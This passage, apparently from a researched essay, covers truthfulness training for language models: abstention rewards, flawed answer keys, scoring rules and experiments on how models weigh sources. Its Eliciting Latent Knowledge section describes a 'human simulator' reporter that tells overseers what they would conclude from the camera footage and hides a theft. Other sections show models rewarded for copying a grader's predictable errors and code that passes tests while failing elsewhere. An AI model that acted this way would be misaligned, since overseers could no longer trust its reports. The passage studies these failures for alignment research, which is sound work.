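They met the opposite problem with open-ended mathematics. The smaller model almost never abstained before training, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained, though its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%. To get it to abstain, they first had to train it on examples that included abstentions.

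### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built on the same principle by researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Its score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The paper also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get fully right.

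At the test's launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. A year later, on a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 79% of questions correctly. Those two figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, that share is only 4%, the lowest of any model on the list. The next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers. A low rate shows restraint, whether or not the model knows much.

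Whether Fable 5.2 is the most truthful of these models depends on the price of an error. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a 90% threshold, nine points per wrong answer, its 79 correct and 12 wrong answers per 100 questions would come to about −29. A model that refused every question would score 0. (If the instructions had announced that penalty, Fable 5.2 might have abstained more.)

Developers can reduce guessing without giving up knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the version of the test before the revision, OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

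### Where the right answers come from

All these results depend on the answer key. To write the AA-Omniscience key, Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent that turned facts from what they call authoritative publications, such as official documentation and well-recognised reference works, into questions with short answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the recorded answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The agent took this number from a document, and nobody checked it by experiment. A second language model marks answers against the key.

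The score therefore indirectly measures agreement with reliable sources. The test can't be faulted for this, because there is hardly any other way to write 6,000 questions. But training a model on such an answer key would be much like rewarding it for answers that reliable sources support, as it would have been with an answer key about chromosomes written in 1950.

TruthfulQA, the test on which GopherCite did so badly, defines truth more explicitly. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who wrote its 817 questions in 2021, count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. Claims that hold only within a belief system or tradition count as false, so astrology, folklore and advertising slogans get no credit. An answer is truthful if it doesn't assert anything false, so "no comment" passes. The test scores informativeness separately.

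Lin, Hilton and Evans used literal truth as their standard, and they decided which claims met it using publicly available evidence that they judged reliable. They wrote lists of true and false reference answers for each question and attached a source, often a Wikipedia page. Two outside researchers checked samples of the questions and disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that many of these disagreements came from carelessness. Training can use sources to judge answers and still aim at truth, as long as people can correct the reference answers when the sources turn out to be wrong.

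Harder questions tend to have less accurate answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In July 2025, the research nonprofit FutureHouse used an AI research tool and human experts to check a sample of the exam's chemistry and biology answers against published research. It estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of them. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key said oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which lasted for less than a thousandth of a second, and theorists expect that it would be neither a gas nor inert. The exam's makers then organised their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of subjects.

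The way people choose hard questions is probably part of the reason. The exam's makers kept questions that leading models had failed, but a model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong answer key is also marked as failing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. Discarding every question on which the models match the key leaves 95 good questions and all 50 bad ones, so the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%.

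Artificial Analysis describes a refined version, HLE-Diamond, which now offers 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Such refinement can remove mistakes that reviewers notice. FutureHouse found conflicts by reading papers, so its audit checked whether the literature supported an answer key that was meant to be correct. It would have approved any wrong answer in the key if the papers contained the same error.

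### Random and predictable errors in the key

How much does a wrong key matter? Take a yes-or-no claim that a model believes with 90% confidence, and a key that is wrong on 10% of questions, at random. If the model answers "true", it matches the key when the claim is true and the key is right, or when the claim is false and the key is wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

"False" matches the key with probability 0.18. Under TruthRL's rewards, "true" earns 0.64 on average, abstaining earns 0 and "false" earns −0.64. With a perfect key, "true" would have earned 0.80, so the key's errors weaken the training signal, but the believed answer still earns the highest average reward. The same holds for any error rate e below one half, because a claim believed with probability p matches the key with probability e + (1 − 2e)p, which is above one half whenever p is.

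Random errors in the answer key do a little harm when the reward depends on confidence. If a developer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 85%, the model will learn to abstain on claims it is 90% confident in, because its answers on those claims match the key only 82% of the time.

Now suppose the key's writer copied the answer from a textbook that the model has also read. The model is still 90% sure that the claim is true, but it is 97% sure that the key's answer is "false". Answering "true" now scores −0.94 on average, and answering "false" scores +0.94. The model gets the highest reward for the answer it thinks is wrong, and a higher reward for "I don't know" than for the answer it believes. Training this way makes the model less honest in the strict sense, although the developer set out to reward truth.

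An answer key with random errors and one with predictable errors may have the same error rate. Suppose a model can answer all 1,000 questions in a set correctly and does so. If the key is wrong about 100 of them, the model gets 900 marks of +1 and 100 of −1, for a total of 800. If the errors are random, no other policy can be expected to do better. If they are predictable, a model can earn 1,000 by always giving the key's answer, and more capable models will be better at predicting the errors. So anyone judging whether a key is safe to train on needs to know how its errors arose as well as how many there are.

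Testimony contains many predictable errors. Old textbooks share the same outdated numbers, and question writers share the same misconceptions. Even the answer "oganesson" is fairly easy to predict for a model that has learned how often writers of hard exam questions use tricks.

A suspiciously high score can reveal the problem. If careful reviewers find that 10% of an answer key is wrong, a perfectly truthful model should score about 90% on it. A model that scores 97% must be reproducing most of the errors, whether it learned them as facts or as the answers graders want.

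### Reporting what is so or what the grader will think

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse a more general form of the same problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A good enough predictor has to represent the theft somehow to forecast the picture, but the people who run the vault see only the video.

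They would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. So they add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about cases they cannot judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

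- The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and says so in human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

If the people labelling the training data make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers in training and get identical rewards. Their answers differ only when a sophisticated theft fools the camera, in which case the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the labels contain systematic errors, the simulator gets more reward because it copies them, just as a model that repeats an answer key benefits from the key's predictable errors. In 1950, a model that had worked out that humans have 46 chromosomes would have answered "46" as a translator and "48" as a simulator.

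Christiano and colleagues do not think that data errors are the hardest part of the problem, and they suggest several remedies:

- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Train a second AI system to point out how the person might be mistaken, so that doubtful cases drop out of the training data.
- Find training methods that need fewer examples. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should leave few or no errors to copy.
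- Look for the few examples that most influence whether the model becomes a simulator, and check or discard those.

All four would help with an ordinary answer key. The first two would in effect let the grader abstain, which current keys rarely allow. Leaving a disputed question unmarked loses a little training data, but a confident wrong mark teaches the model that agreeing with the grader is rewarded.

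They worry more that training could favor the simulator even with perfect labels, for example because imitating a person is simpler than translating a very complicated predictor. Proposals for preventing this have run into difficulties. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one family of proposals, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. A simulator can get around this by using the state as a random number to choose among situations that would look the same to a person.

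This is a worst-case analysis, not an observation of a trained model. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. An optimist could reply that a model which says what it believes needs no separate theory of its graders, and that a few predictable errors might add too little reward to make such a theory worth learning. Christiano and colleagues partly agree, since they expect that any method that favors the translator will tolerate some errors, though nobody knows how many. But the argument requires only a grader that makes consistent mistakes and a model that can learn them, not a superhuman system or a diamond.

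### Paying for honest probabilities

So far the model has had to choose between an answer and silence, but it could instead say how likely it thinks a claim is. The scoring rule determines whether it has reason to do so truthfully. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A model that thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and says so has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it claims to be certain, the expected penalty falls to 0.10, so this rule trains the model to exaggerate its confidence.

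The Brier score squares the distance. For a model that believes a claim with probability p and states r, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term does not depend on the probability the model states, and the second is zero only if that probability matches what the model believes. For a model that is 90% confident, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.09, while claiming certainty gives 0.10. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its real probability.

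A proper scoring rule gives a model a reason to report its real probability that the answer key will mark a claim true, but it doesn't correct errors in the key. If the key errs at random 10% of the time, the claim that the model believes at 90% will be marked true 82% of the time, so training will pull the stated probability from 0.90 down to 0.82. Even claims that the model is certain of will drift to 0.90. This distortion is mild, and a developer who knows the error rate can correct for it. The distortion is much larger with the key copied from the textbook, where the best-scoring report is 0.03 for a claim that the model thinks is very probably true.

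Used alone, the Brier score also has a loophole when the model chooses its own answers. It could answer every question with nonsense, give each answer a probability of zero, and get a perfect score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which appeared in 2025, Damani and colleagues close it by paying 1 point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, and an honest statement of that probability, the expected reward is

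p − p(1 − p) = p²

The combined reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so it encourages the model both to give its best answer and to state how unsure it is. In experiments, ordinary training on right and wrong answers made models' stated confidence less accurate. The combined reward made it much more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers, and the improvement extended to kinds of questions not included in the training.

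### Checks that need less trust

A few kinds of question can be checked almost without relying on anyone's word. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each one follows from the rules, with no information about who wrote the proof or where it appeared. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

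Mathematicians had relied on those arguments for decades, and a support reward would have reinforced a model for repeating the faulty steps. But the specialists had been right that the theorem was true. Formal checking still requires some trust, because people have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem and that the checking program works.

Running a program is a similar but weaker check. A grader can give the program some inputs and see whether it returns the right outputs. This shows only that the program works on those inputs, so a model can learn to write code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere. Someone also has to write the expected outputs, so the grader still needs a small answer key.

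Forecasts cover a wider range of subjects. If a model gives a probability that some event will happen by June, its forecast can be graded by whether the event happens, and no textbook could have contained that outcome when the model answered. In a 2025 paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. It forecast about as accurately as o1, a much larger OpenAI model of the time, and its probabilities were considerably better calibrated, meaning that things it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. The grader still relies on testimony, since it usually learns the outcomes from news reports or official statistics, but reports of who won an election are much more reliable than opinions about who will win.

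There is some evidence that training on these checkable questions also makes models more truthful on other tasks. Wei and colleagues found that their model, trained only on factual questions, also improved on GSM8K's school mathematics, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and correct ones rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. The model also abstained selectively. In comparison questions of the form "Which is larger, A or B?", one of the answers is always at least 50% likely, so the reward gives no reason to abstain. On these questions, its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, while correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%.

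However, researchers can measure transfer only on questions that have an answer key. These results support the idea that a model can learn general habits, such as withholding weak guesses and stating sensible probabilities. They are much weaker evidence about claims on which specialists disagree, or agree but are wrong. A model might also learn to report what it believes when events or proofs will determine its score, and what graders believe when an answer key will. This would be the human simulator again, but only on questions that nobody can check.

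Developers can turn some disputes into forecasts. A developer cannot directly grade a model's opinion of a contested psychology experiment, but can ask for the probability that a planned replication will get the same result, then grade that forecast when the replication is done. In 1950, someone could have asked how many chromosomes the clearest photographs of human cells would show in 1960. The textbooks gave 48, and a model that took Painter's remark about his best cells seriously might have put 20% on 46. In 1960, that forecast would have earned a better Brier score than the textbooks' certainty, but nobody could have graded it sooner.

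## How language models weigh sources and claims

Before developers apply honesty rewards, a model may already give some sources more weight than others. During pre-training, information about a passage's source can help the model predict text. For example, an encyclopedia entry about a town is usually a better guide to what other documents contain about the town than an anonymous forum post is.

### Trust that nobody rewarded

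Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed in a controlled experiment that a source's past usefulness can change how a model learns from it. They took Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, and a set of facts about 4,000 famous people, and gave the people random strings as aliases. The experiment then went as follows:

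1. In the first round of training, the model reads definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is Cleopatra. The first string is a tag that plays the part of a source. One tag appears only on true definitions and a second tag only on false ones.
2. In the same round, the model reads questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. These answers agree with the first tag's definitions and contradict the second's.
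3. In the second round, the model reads new definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions at all.
4. The researchers then ask it about the new aliases.

The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition carried the tag that had marked accurate definitions in the first round. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the definitions with that tag more when answering. The tags were random strings, and nothing in the second round favoured either, so the difference must have come from the first round. The effect was small but clear over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text.

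A tag's record of accuracy could even outweigh direct evidence. In one variation, the good tag was right about 95% of aliases and the bad tag was wrong about 95%. The model used the good tag's few false definitions more than the bad tag's few true ones, although its training questions and answers contradicted those false definitions and agreed with the true ones. When both tags were right half the time, the tag made no difference.

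The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with size. This may be partly because the experiment only works if the model knows about the people involved, for instance that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect also grew when the researchers used smaller batches, so the algorithm averaged over fewer examples before each adjustment of the weights. It practically disappeared when one batch held the whole dataset, but the model then learned everything else less well too. Small batches are thought to favour weights for which learning from one example also helps with others, which would fit these results. One result fits badly, because when the researchers asked directly for the person behind a new alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the previously accurate tag.

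Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation for the effect, and they used only toy data, so we don't know how strong it is in real pre-training. If it does occur there, it tracks agreement with the rest of the training text, which is not the same as truth. They worry that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could make bad sources look consistent.

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a related experiment with sources that have ordinary names, such as TechNews. The training text contained descriptions of fictional chatbots and examples of their behaviour, and the examples matched one source's descriptions more often than another's. In every condition, the model learned to give the answers of the more reliable source.

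Later researchers have labelled sources during pre-training itself. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address before its text, since addresses are easy to collect. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) did as well on standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality did not help in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores work about as well as web addresses if they are fine-grained enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, reports that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. Together, these studies are good evidence that models can learn something from provenance,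 but weak evidence about trust, because a model can score higher on general tests without believing better sources more.

### When two documents disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested trust more directly by giving models two documents that contradict each other. They used 13 open models (models whose weights anyone can download) with between 3 and 72 billion weights. The documents were short tables about invented people, buildings and companies, so no model could know the answer, and the two tables in each of the 7,440 pairs differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were also invented. The model had to choose between answers A and B, first without any sources and then with a source on each table, and the researchers calculated

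preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

They showed every pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first table would not look like trust.

All 13 models favoured information with a source over information without one. When both tables had sources, the models overall preferred government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also leaned toward newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference. Most models chose an answer even when they could have said the question can't be answered, which would have been reasonable because the two tables were equally plausible.

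Repetition reversed the order. The researchers compared one government table with social media evidence for the opposite answer, in three versions:

| Social media evidence | Average shift compared with a single user's table | Which side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
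| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The first two versions contain the same evidence, two people who agree, and the third contains only one person. A sensible reader would treat the first two alike and ignore the duplicate in the third, since a copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The models instead responded strongly to a second copy of the text and only weakly to a second witness. This is a problem for any support reward in which a language model reads the retrieved passages, because web searches often return the same text several times.

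Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the untrained version gave when it appeared once. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government table conflicted with one that had no source, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The training had included only newspapers and individuals, so it also worked on new kinds of source. However, deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in this experiment. Real web pages repeat each other in different words, and nobody has shown that the training helps with those.

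### A claim against the model's own answer

A model often has an answer of its own before it reads a source. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a test called Learn2Discern to measure what happens then. It uses questions with numerical answers, including trivia, real search queries, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. Each trial has three steps:

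1. The model answers the question. This is its prior.
2. It reads that a named news outlet gives a certain number. The researchers make this claim by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.
3. It answers again. This is its posterior, and the distance from the prior is the size of the update.

The 132 outlets are real, and half of them have low reliability scores on a scale that combines several well-known ratings. The researchers paired outlets with claims at random, so a reliable outlet was as likely as a fringe one to be wrong. This allowed them to measure two properties separately. Source discernment means changing one's answer more for a more reliable source, and they measure it as the rank correlation between the size of the update and the outlet's reliability. Truth discernment means changing one's answer more for a claim that brings it closer to the truth. For this they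 need the improvement that a claim offers:

improvement = |prior − truth| − |claim − truth|

Humans have 46 chromosomes. If a model's prior is 48, its error is 2, so a claim of 46 offers an improvement of 2 − 0 = 2, and a claim of 92 offers 2 − 46 = −44. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the model's update and the improvement the claim offers. A model that updated at random would score 0 on both correlations.

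Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, including these:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer against a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Source discernment was close to zero for every model, with a high of 0.06. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

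These correlations could understate the models' sensitivity to sources, because updates on national incomes will be larger than updates on percentages, whatever the source. A second measure avoids this by comparing two outlets on the same question with the same distortion. Models made the larger update for the more reliable outlet 51% to 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Larger and newer models were better at truth discernment and at keeping correct answers, but not at source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models that reason better can more easily tell whether a claim fits their existing knowledge, while judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, is several generations behind OpenAI's current models. The trend suggests that current models would score higher on truth discernment, but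 it gives little reason to expect better source discernment.

Even truth discernment was modest. When models were wrong and changed their answer, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it (22.1% of all trials versus 21.3%). They handled claims best on the question sets where their own answers were already most accurate. A model that checks claims against its own knowledge can do little to check them on subjects it doesn't know, where it most needs outside sources.

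A consistent answer may also be easier to change than it looks. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context cut its accuracy on them to 33.8%. Accuracy fell less when a model also knew related facts. In one test of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 16.0% where its related knowledge was most consistent and by 25.7% where it was least consistent. This makes sense if a model weighs a false claim against all the related facts it knows, not just against one memorised answer.

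### Misjudging a source or ignoring the judgment

A model may show low source discernment because it lacks information about which outlets are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguished between these causes by asking models to rate each outlet before updating.

The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the professional scores, so they were partly accurate but wrong for many outlets. With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089 against the professional scores and 0.46 against the models' own ratings. If a model's updates had followed its own ratings exactly, its discernment against the professional scores would have been about 0.41, so the models still didn't use most of the information they had about the outlets.

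The figure of 0.46 may overstate how much the models use their knowledge of outlets. If a model sees the claim before it rates the outlet, it may give a low rating and then make a small update, both because the claim looks wrong. The rating and the update would then agree even if the model used no knowledge of the outlet.

### When the prompt gives the source's accuracy

A prompt can remove the first problem by giving the source's accuracy outright. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, added sentences to multiple-choice exam questions in English and four Indian languages, such as one stating that a source that is correct 90% of the time chose option C. The option was always wrong. They then counted how often a model switched to it on questions that it had answered correctly without the added sentence:

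| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% | Source right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching to a wrong answer looks bad, but the model doesn't know that the answer is wrong. Let p be its probability that its own answer is right and r the source's accuracy. If the source errs independently of the model, and both the source's errors and the model's doubts are spread evenly over the other options, the odds in favour of the source's answer over the model's own are

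(r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − p) / p)

These odds are above 1 exactly when r is greater than p, so the model should switch when the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. At 80% confidence, the model should switch for a source that is right 90% of the time, which gives odds of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, but not for one that is right half the time, which gives odds of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25.

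By this standard, Gemma's pattern is the most sensible of the four, although it switched to the most wrong answers with the 90% source. Qwen's switches with the 20% source are hard to defend. GPT-5.4 did best if we count only switches to wrong answers, but it got just 46.0% of the questions right on its own, so it may have given the 90% source too little weight. Whether it did depends on how confident it was in the answers it got right, which Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could, and current models might use the numbers better with it turned on.

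A plain label can influence models' answers as much as a number does. Models switched answers 41.1% of the time when told that a "subject expert" had chosen the wrong option, and 12.5% of the time when told that "most people" had. With the expert label, GPT-5.4 switched least often, at 17.0%, and Gemma most often, at 66.0%.

Some of this movement has nothing to do with reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests Gemma and Qwen models on questions for which chance accuracy is 25%, which implies four options. If a source has a stated accuracy of r and its errors are spread evenly, the likelihood ratio for the option it names is 3r/(1 − r). At 25% accuracy the ratio is 1, so the hint should have no effect. At 0% the ratio is 0, so the model should rule the option out. Yet both models moved substantially toward the named option in both cases. They also moved further for a source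 with a stated accuracy of 1% than for one with 5%. Just mentioning an answer seems to make the models favor it, much as repeating a table did in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

### Hearsay and the limits of expertise

Models distinguish a report from an established fact. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), a model reads about an everyday scene, estimates how likely a statement about it is, and then gets one more piece of information. The prompt introduces this information either as something "you learned" or with the words "Someone said that". Jhang ran the test on 15 combinations of model and settings, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. New facts moved the estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the average movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when the same information was presented as hearsay.

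For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the reduction was 5.4 points out of 25.3, or about a fifth. The data can't show whether that is the right amount, because they record only the direction each fact should move the estimate. Several models also moved in the wrong direction more often when the information was hearsay (11.7% of the time instead of 9.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol). Jhang takes this as a sign that the hearsay wording does more than shrink the movement. The increase could also be partly noise, since random variation reverses small movements more often than large ones.

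The tendency to follow a prompt over memory seems to begin before post-training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares how models respond to beliefs worded in different ways. It finds that models that have only been pre-trained generally follow statements that contradict their memory at least as often as the versions later trained as assistants do.

A source can also be reliable about one subject and not another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a record of two villagers who each forecast a river's level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models trusted the better forecaster more about the river, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Five also trusted the better forecaster more about natural explanations of other local events, such as a fever that might have come from the goat pens, by 18.2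 to 30.3 points. For spiritual explanations, such as a fever from the spirits of a burial ground, the difference was at most 5.8 points.

Some of that gap could arise because the models initially gave spirits such low probabilities, mostly 5% or less. But a record of 18 right out of 20 suggests a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise a 5% probability to 32%. The models therefore seem to have treated skill with rivers as irrelevant to spirits, which is reasonable. When the prompt described a village where spirits exist, the gap remained in four of the five models. Guan used only eight pairs of explanations, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

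Models and people do not always agree on which speaker is more credible on a subject. Guan also had models rate vague New Age sentences attributed to a physicist or a spiritual leader. The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader, whereas people in an earlier survey of 24 countries had found the physicist more credible. When Guan rewrote the sentences in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most models favoured the physicist. A single reliability score per source would not reflect these differences between subjects, and Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that scores for each combination of source and subject do not exist on a large scale.

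### Why the tests seem to disagree

Some experiments find that sources heavily influence models' judgments. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences among sources sometimes completely override the content, and that simple instructions often fail to remove these preferences. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of identical news articles under different mastheads. For one model, changing the masthead from the *National Enquirer* to *The New York Times* raised the probability of answering "yes" on credibility from about 1% to 99.8%. That model's ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings. It is unclear how these findings fit with Learn2Discern, where reliability hardly mattered.

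The tests ask models to do different things:

| Test | What the model decides | Can it judge the claim without the source? | Influence of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Cao | Whether a news source is credible | The claim is not the question | Very large |
| Schuster and colleagues | Which of two invented facts to accept | No | Consistent, but of varying size |
| Guan | How likely an explanation is, given a forecaster's record | Partly | Large for related subjects |
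| Ravikiran and Vohra | Whether to abandon an answer | Yes | From almost none to large |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | How far to move a number | Yes | Close to none |

Liao and Cao asked models directly whether a source was trustworthy, so it is expected that the outlet's name affected the answers. Their result shows that models have some knowledge of source reliability. The models studied by Ashkinaze and colleagues also showed some of this knowledge when they rated outlets, but they left much of it unused in the separate step of revising their answers.

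The kind of difference between sources also matters. A model can tell a government office from a random username, or a 90% reliability rating from a 20% one, using only the words in the prompt. Learn2Discern uses only news outlets, so a model has to use what it learned in training about how they differ. It also presents one source at a time, while Schuster and colleagues present two side by side and give the model no other basis for choosing between the claims.

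A consistent preference can be small. Gemma-3-4B is one of the 13 models with a clear order of preference, but it preferred government tables to social media tables by only 3.4 points. The tests gave similar results on popularity, since Schuster and colleagues' models also favored larger newspapers. The results suggest that models can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones in a rough and partly accurate way. This ability affects their responses when the source is the most obvious cue, but the effect mostly disappears when a model already has its own answer and is responding to a specific claim.

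### Prompts and rankings that use source ratings

If the knowledge exists but goes unused, an instruction might bring it out. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four additions to their prompt, and each helped with something:

- Rating the outlet's reliability before updating improved source discernment.
- Checking whether the original answer was correct helped models keep correct answers.
- Reasoning step by step improved two of the measures related to truth.
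- Combining the prior and the new evidence in a Bayesian way improved source discernment, but the models then updated too much and gave up more correct answers.

The last result is a reason not to improve source discernment alone. A model that makes large updates for good outlets and fairly large ones for bad outlets scores well on source discernment but still ends up believing false claims. Even with the rating prompt, source discernment stayed below 0.1. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a simple test of media literacy, likewise found that models struggle to ignore untrustworthy web sources, although it gave them at most two relevant sources at a time.

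A developer can also apply the ratings before the model reads anything. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes a search system that multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. The weight is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.40 and ranks below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.5, which scores about 0.48.

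In a test with ten medical questions and 120 documents, the weighting raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. The share of planted false documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions. Documents counted as relevant if they were on the right topic, so the gain in relevance doesn't show that answers would be more accurate. The researchers chose the weights by hand. False documents with respectable labels were harder to move down the ranking.

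Training might work better than either method. Ashkinaze and colleagues have released about 280,000 more questions that developers could train on. But if developers paired those questions with outlets the way the test does, rewarding correct answers would not teach a model to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Reliable and unreliable outlets are wrong equally often in the test, so a model would get the most reward by ignoring the outlet. Ravikiran and Vohra's prompts would be worse, because the source that is supposedly right 90% of the time is always wrong. A correctness reward can teach a model to trust good sources only if those sources are right more often in the training examples, as the accurate tag was in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first round.

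## When credible sources were wrong

In ordinary use, unlike in these tests, reliable sources are right more often than unreliable ones, so a model has good reason to trust them. But they do make mistakes. Two mistakes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic have well-documented dates, so we can work out what each reward would have taught a model before and after the corrections.

### "NOT airborne"

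On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". The graphic in the tweet, *FACT CHECK* (2020), said that an infected person's droplets are "too heavy to hang in the air". In a press notice the next day, *Coronavirus* (2020), WHO called the claim that COVID-19 was airborne "INCORRECT" and asked readers to help stop misinformation.

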